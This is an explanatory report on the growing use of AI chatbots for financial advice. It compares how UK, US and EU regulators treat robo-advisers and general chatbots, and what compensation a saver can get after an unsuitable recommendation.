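In surveys of retail investors in several countries by the trading platform eToro, the share who used AI tools to pick or change investments rose from 13% in 2024 to 19% in 2025. Lloyds Banking Group estimated in late 2025 that more than half of UK adults used AI to help manage their money. In the United States, Intuit's Credit Karma reported in 2025 that 66% of people who had used generative AI had asked it for financial advice.

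| Survey | Who the figure covers | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| eToro, 2024 | Retail investors in several countries | Using AI to pick or change investments | 13% |
| Mills, April 2026 | UK bank customers who do anything to manage their money | Using AI to help | 16% |
| Mills, April 2026 | Those who review investments | Using AI to help | 20% |
| Lloyds, 2025 | UK adults | Using AI to help manage money | Over half |
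| Credit Karma, 2025 | Americans who had used generative AI | Having asked it for financial advice | 66% |
| FCA, July 2026 | Less experienced UK investors aged 18 to 40 | Having used AI for help with investing | About 80% |

The figures differ mostly because the surveys asked different people about different things. Credit Karma's 66% is a share of people who have tried generative AI. If half of all adults had tried it, that would be a third of adults. The FCA's 80% is a share of young people who are new to investing, and it includes anyone who has ever used AI for this purpose. About two-thirds reported doing so occasionally or regularly. eToro's question was much narrower, because a person can ask a chatbot to explain a pension without letting it choose a fund.

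The gap between the Lloyds and Yonder figures is harder to explain, since both surveyed UK adults. Differences in wording and timeframe probably explain much of it. Someone who asked ChatGPT for a cheap recipe or a budget template could reasonably answer yes to one question and no to the other. Several of these companies also sell AI products and benefit from the impression that such products are widely used.

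The Yonder survey is the best guide to the general population because its sample was large and matched the population on age, region and other characteristics, and its questions covered particular activities. The results imply that about 15% of UK bank customers use AI for their finances. Few of them hand over much control. One in five of these users, or about 3% of all customers, had uploaded personal data such as bank statements. When Yonder described possible future services, 36% of customers would use AI that only assists, 30% would use AI that acts with permission, and 20% would use AI that acts alone within limits they had set.

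Trust also varies with the group surveyed. In the FCA's July survey, 56% of young investors trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for television and radio and 29% for social media influencers. Among bank customers in general, 26% agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, and 36% disagreed.

### Where UK law draws the line

UK law regulates activities, so a company needs the FCA's authorisation if it carries out a listed activity, such as advising on investments, "by way of business". Mills explains this phrase as meaning continuously and for commercial purposes. Lawyers call the boundary of the regulated activities the regulatory perimeter.

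Advice in this sense means a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, such as "You are 35 and have no debts, so put £10,000 into this fund." A general statement such as "Funds that hold shares can lose value over a few years" is only guidance. Since 2026, a rule called targeted support has also let authorised firms make recommendations to groups of customers with common characteristics without fully assessing each person.

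A robo-adviser recommends a portfolio to a particular client for a fee, so it clearly falls within the regulatory perimeter. It must check that the portfolio is suitable and follow the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It must also follow the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named individuals answerable for how the firm is run.

The FCA treats general-purpose chatbots as outside its regulatory perimeter because their makers did not set them up to help with financial advice or decisions. It says a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. Whether a statement counts as regulated advice can therefore depend on which service produced it. ChatGPT's Finances feature would be a difficult case if OpenAI brought it to the UK, because OpenAI designed it for questions about money.

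Gareth Fatchett, a solicitor, disputes the FCA's position that users of general-purpose models receive no regulated advice. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), he argues that this claim "deserves serious scrutiny", and he tested it by asking several widely available models for specific financial advice. His argument is strong on the content of the answers, because a chatbot that knows a user's age, income and goals can name a fund and an amount, and a human adviser who wrote the same reply would need authorisation. It is weaker on the "by way of business" test, because OpenAI or Google could reply that they run a general service in which investment questions are a small part. That reply becomes less convincing the more a company charges for financial features or earns from referrals.

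Mills divides AI services into five levels, according to whether a person uses the AI as a tool, works with it, takes its recommendations, approves its actions or just monitors it. The Senior Managers Regime works well at the first three levels. But the boundary of regulation becomes harder to draw from the third level on, because AI there makes personalized recommendations that resemble regulated advice. Many chatbot users already use AI at that level.

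#### The review and the response

Mills's July 2026 report made seven recommendations. The first was for the FCA to review, within three to six months, how people use general-purpose chatbots for savings, investments, pensions and debt, and how the legal tests apply to them. The FCA could then amend its guidance, ask the government to change the regulatory perimeter, or make no changes.

The FCA responded on October 19 in a speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the FCA is building six of the seven recommendations into existing work. It also asked chatbot providers for clear and consistent disclaimers about financial information and advice, but set no deadline. The FCA's *AI in financial services*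 (2026), also published on October 19, gives examples of good and poor practice that add no new requirements. Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, told a trade magazine that the regulator would not push for new legislation (Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026)).

Disclaimers alone are unlikely to correct the beliefs found in the surveys. Chatbots in the earlier portfolio test already attached one to nearly every answer. Most users know that the answer might be wrong but not that the Ombudsman would turn their complaint away, and the disclaimers cover only the first point.

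The FCA has taken a firmer line on AI agents. In November it set out, in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), what it expects of companies that build them for finance. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that some of these products may need authorisation at launch and others may come to need it as they develop. The FCA is mainly concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed. A company could therefore need authorisation for an agent that buys a fund for a UK saver, while a general chatbot that only tells her which fund to buy needs none.

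### The United States

In the US, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. A registered robo-adviser owes its clients the same fiduciary duty as a human adviser. In 2017, SEC staff issued guidance on how robo-advisers can meet this duty. It covered explaining the limits of their software and collecting enough information through questionnaires to support the advice. Brokers come under a separate rule, Regulation Best Interest, when they recommend an investment to a retail customer.

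This law does not clearly cover general chatbots. A subscription could count as compensation, but a company may argue that its business is answering questions of every kind rather than advising on securities. It may also cite the Act's exclusion for publishers, which the Supreme Court applied to an investment newsletter in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) because every reader received the same impersonal advice. A company would find it much harder to call an answer impersonal if a chatbot wrote it for one user after reading their linked accounts, but it is unclear how a court would treat such an answer.

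In July 2023 the SEC proposed stricter rules for the firms it does regulate, but it did not adopt them. Brokers and advisers using predictive software with investors would have had to eliminate, or neutralize the effect of, any conflict of interest that put the firm's interests first, rather than just disclose it. The fund experiment, in which disclosure had no detectable effect, supports that approach.

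Critics objected that the proposal defined the technology so broadly that it could cover an ordinary spreadsheet, and two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, opposed it. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025, along with more than a dozen other proposals. The rule would have applied only to registered firms, so it would not have covered ChatGPT unless OpenAI registered.

### The European Union

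EU law defines investment advice as a personal recommendation to a client about buying, selling or holding a financial instrument. Firms that give it must assess suitability under MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services. One of its detailed regulations covers robo-advisers directly and holds firms fully responsible for the suitability assessment even when they use an automated system.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, has added guidelines on how to do this. Under these guidelines, robo-advisers should test and monitor their algorithms and look for contradictions in a client's answers. Looking for contradictions matters a great deal because many people in the earlier survey chose a different risk level two years later.

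In May 2024 ESMA reminded investment firms that they must act in clients' best interests whatever tools they use, including when employees use public chatbots without their managers' knowledge. In March 2025 it warned investors that public AI tools are not authorised to give investment advice, can produce outdated or false information, and are not obliged to act in the user's interest.

The EU's AI Act does not fill this gap. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not investment advice.

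### One loss, two advisers

Suppose a UK saver has £40,000 that she needs in ten months for a house deposit. She asks for help and mentions the date. The adviser recommends putting 80% in a global stock fund and keeping the rest in cash. Stocks fall 30% and she loses £9,600.

If the advice came from a robo-adviser, she complains to the firm first. If the firm rejects the complaint or takes longer than eight weeks, she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The advice was unsuitable because it ignored a date she had supplied, so the Ombudsman would normally try to restore her to the financial position suitable advice would have left her in. If that meant a savings account paying 4%, she would have earned about £1,300 in interest, so her compensation would be around £10,900. If she accepts the decision, it binds the firm. If the firm has failed, the FSCS can pay up to £85,000.

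She has no right to compensation just because stocks fell. If she had told the robo-adviser that she was investing for 20 years, the same portfolio could have been suitable and she would probably get nothing.

If the advice came from a general chatbot, neither body can help her. She would have to sue the company, and could argue that it was negligent or, if she was a paying user, that it had not provided its service with reasonable care and skill. The company would point to its disclaimers and argue that it never undertook to advise her. Mills notes that consumer law may provide redress in some cases, but the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, found in 2025 that how well that law works depends on context and that it may need reform. A claim for the £9,600 alone would fall under the £10,000 small claims limit in England and Wales, so she could bring it without a lawyer,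 but she would have to prove it without a regulator's help.

In a third version, between these two, her bank puts the same chatbot in its own app and it gives her the same recommendation. According to EconoTimes, the FCA holds that firms remain responsible for AI services supplied by others, so she could complain about the bank in the usual way. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a refund. The airline had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him.

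| | Robo-adviser | Chatbot in her bank's app | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company check that a personal recommendation is suitable? | Yes | Yes | No, on the FCA's view |
| Can she go to the Ombudsman? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the FSCS pay if the company fails? | Up to £85,000 | Up to £85,000 | No |
| Can she sue? | Yes, but she rarely needs to | Yes, but she rarely needs to | Yes, with an uncertain result |

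An American in her position would have weaker rights against the robo-adviser. In 1979 the Supreme Court decided that clients can use the Advisers Act to cancel an adviser's contract and recover fees, but not to claim damages for their losses. For damages they rely on state law, often in private arbitration because the contract requires it. The SEC can also obtain money for clients, as it did from Schwab and Betterment, but it chooses which cases to bring. The US investor compensation fund covers assets that go missing when a broker fails, but not losses from bad advice.

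Her position against the chatbot's provider would be worse still. OpenAI's 2025 US terms limit its liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is more. For a Plus subscriber who has paid $20 a month for a year, that is $240. A court might refuse to enforce the limit in some circumstances, but a saver would have to pay to argue the case. Disclaimers can also help the provider. In 2025 a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI over a false ChatGPT answer, partly because the company had warned users about errors. The disclaimers the FCA wants might therefore inform UK users but also make it harder for them to sue.

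In the EU, her claim against the robo-adviser would depend on national courts and complaints bodies, which vary by country. New EU rules on defective products will cover software that goes on sale after December 9, 2026, but they exclude purely financial losses, so they would not help her with a claim over the chatbot.

### Extending the rules or waiting

PIMFA, which represents UK wealth managers and financial advisers, and the Investment Association, which represents fund managers, want the FCA to review the regulatory perimeter (International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*). PIMFA argues that this would support consumer confidence and keep competition fair for regulated firms. Its members have a commercial interest in the change, since free chatbots compete with them without the cost of compliance staff. But the complaint is reasonable,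 given that firms told Mills the rules stop them from making the kind of personal recommendations that chatbots make freely.

Regulators could also make competition fairer by loosening the rules for firms. Mills suggests that once AI makes fewer mistakes, the FCA might let firms use it for recommendations more tailored to the individual than targeted support allows.

A parliamentary committee warned of "potentially serious harm" to consumers and the financial system. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how existing consumer protection rules apply to firms' use of AI (Freshfields (2026)).

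The FCA is the main advocate of caution about new regulation. Rusu said the answer was "not simply to expand our remit" and that the FCA would clarify the existing boundary (Professional Adviser). When the Mills Review came out, the FCA defended relying on broad principles as the way to keep pace with rapid change. Mills also cautions against rushing to write rules and points out that developers released more than 20 leading models while he worked on the review.

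The better argument for waiting is that strict rules would block good advice as well as bad, and people with no human adviser would lose most. Only about 9% of UK consumers get traditional regulated advice, and around £300 billion sits in accounts that pay little interest. If a chatbot persuades someone to move £10,000 from an account paying 1% to one paying 4%, they gain £300 a year. If the chatbot's maker needed authorisation for every such answer, it might block questions about money, and that person would miss out on the £300.

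Mills wants the FCA to intervene on the basis of observed harm, but complaints are one of the main ways a regulator learns about harm, and the Ombudsman can't take complaints about general chatbots. Savers could lose their house deposits without appearing in any official figures. Rusu wants firms' reports of major incidents to cover serious AI failures and near misses, which would help with banks and robo-advisers but would miss chatbots that no regulated firm operates. The FCA would need to collect those chatbot cases itself, for example through a reporting form for people who have lost money by following a chatbot's advice.

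The government also has options short of full authorisation. Mills points to the Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury can apply rules to a specific activity without requiring the company to become an authorised firm. The government could use it to ban companies from taking payment to recommend an investment in a chatbot's answer. This would address the conflicts of interest described in the previous section without requiring OpenAI or Google to assess every user's finances. It would not help the saver with the house deposit, because her chatbot gave her bad advice without having a conflict of interest.
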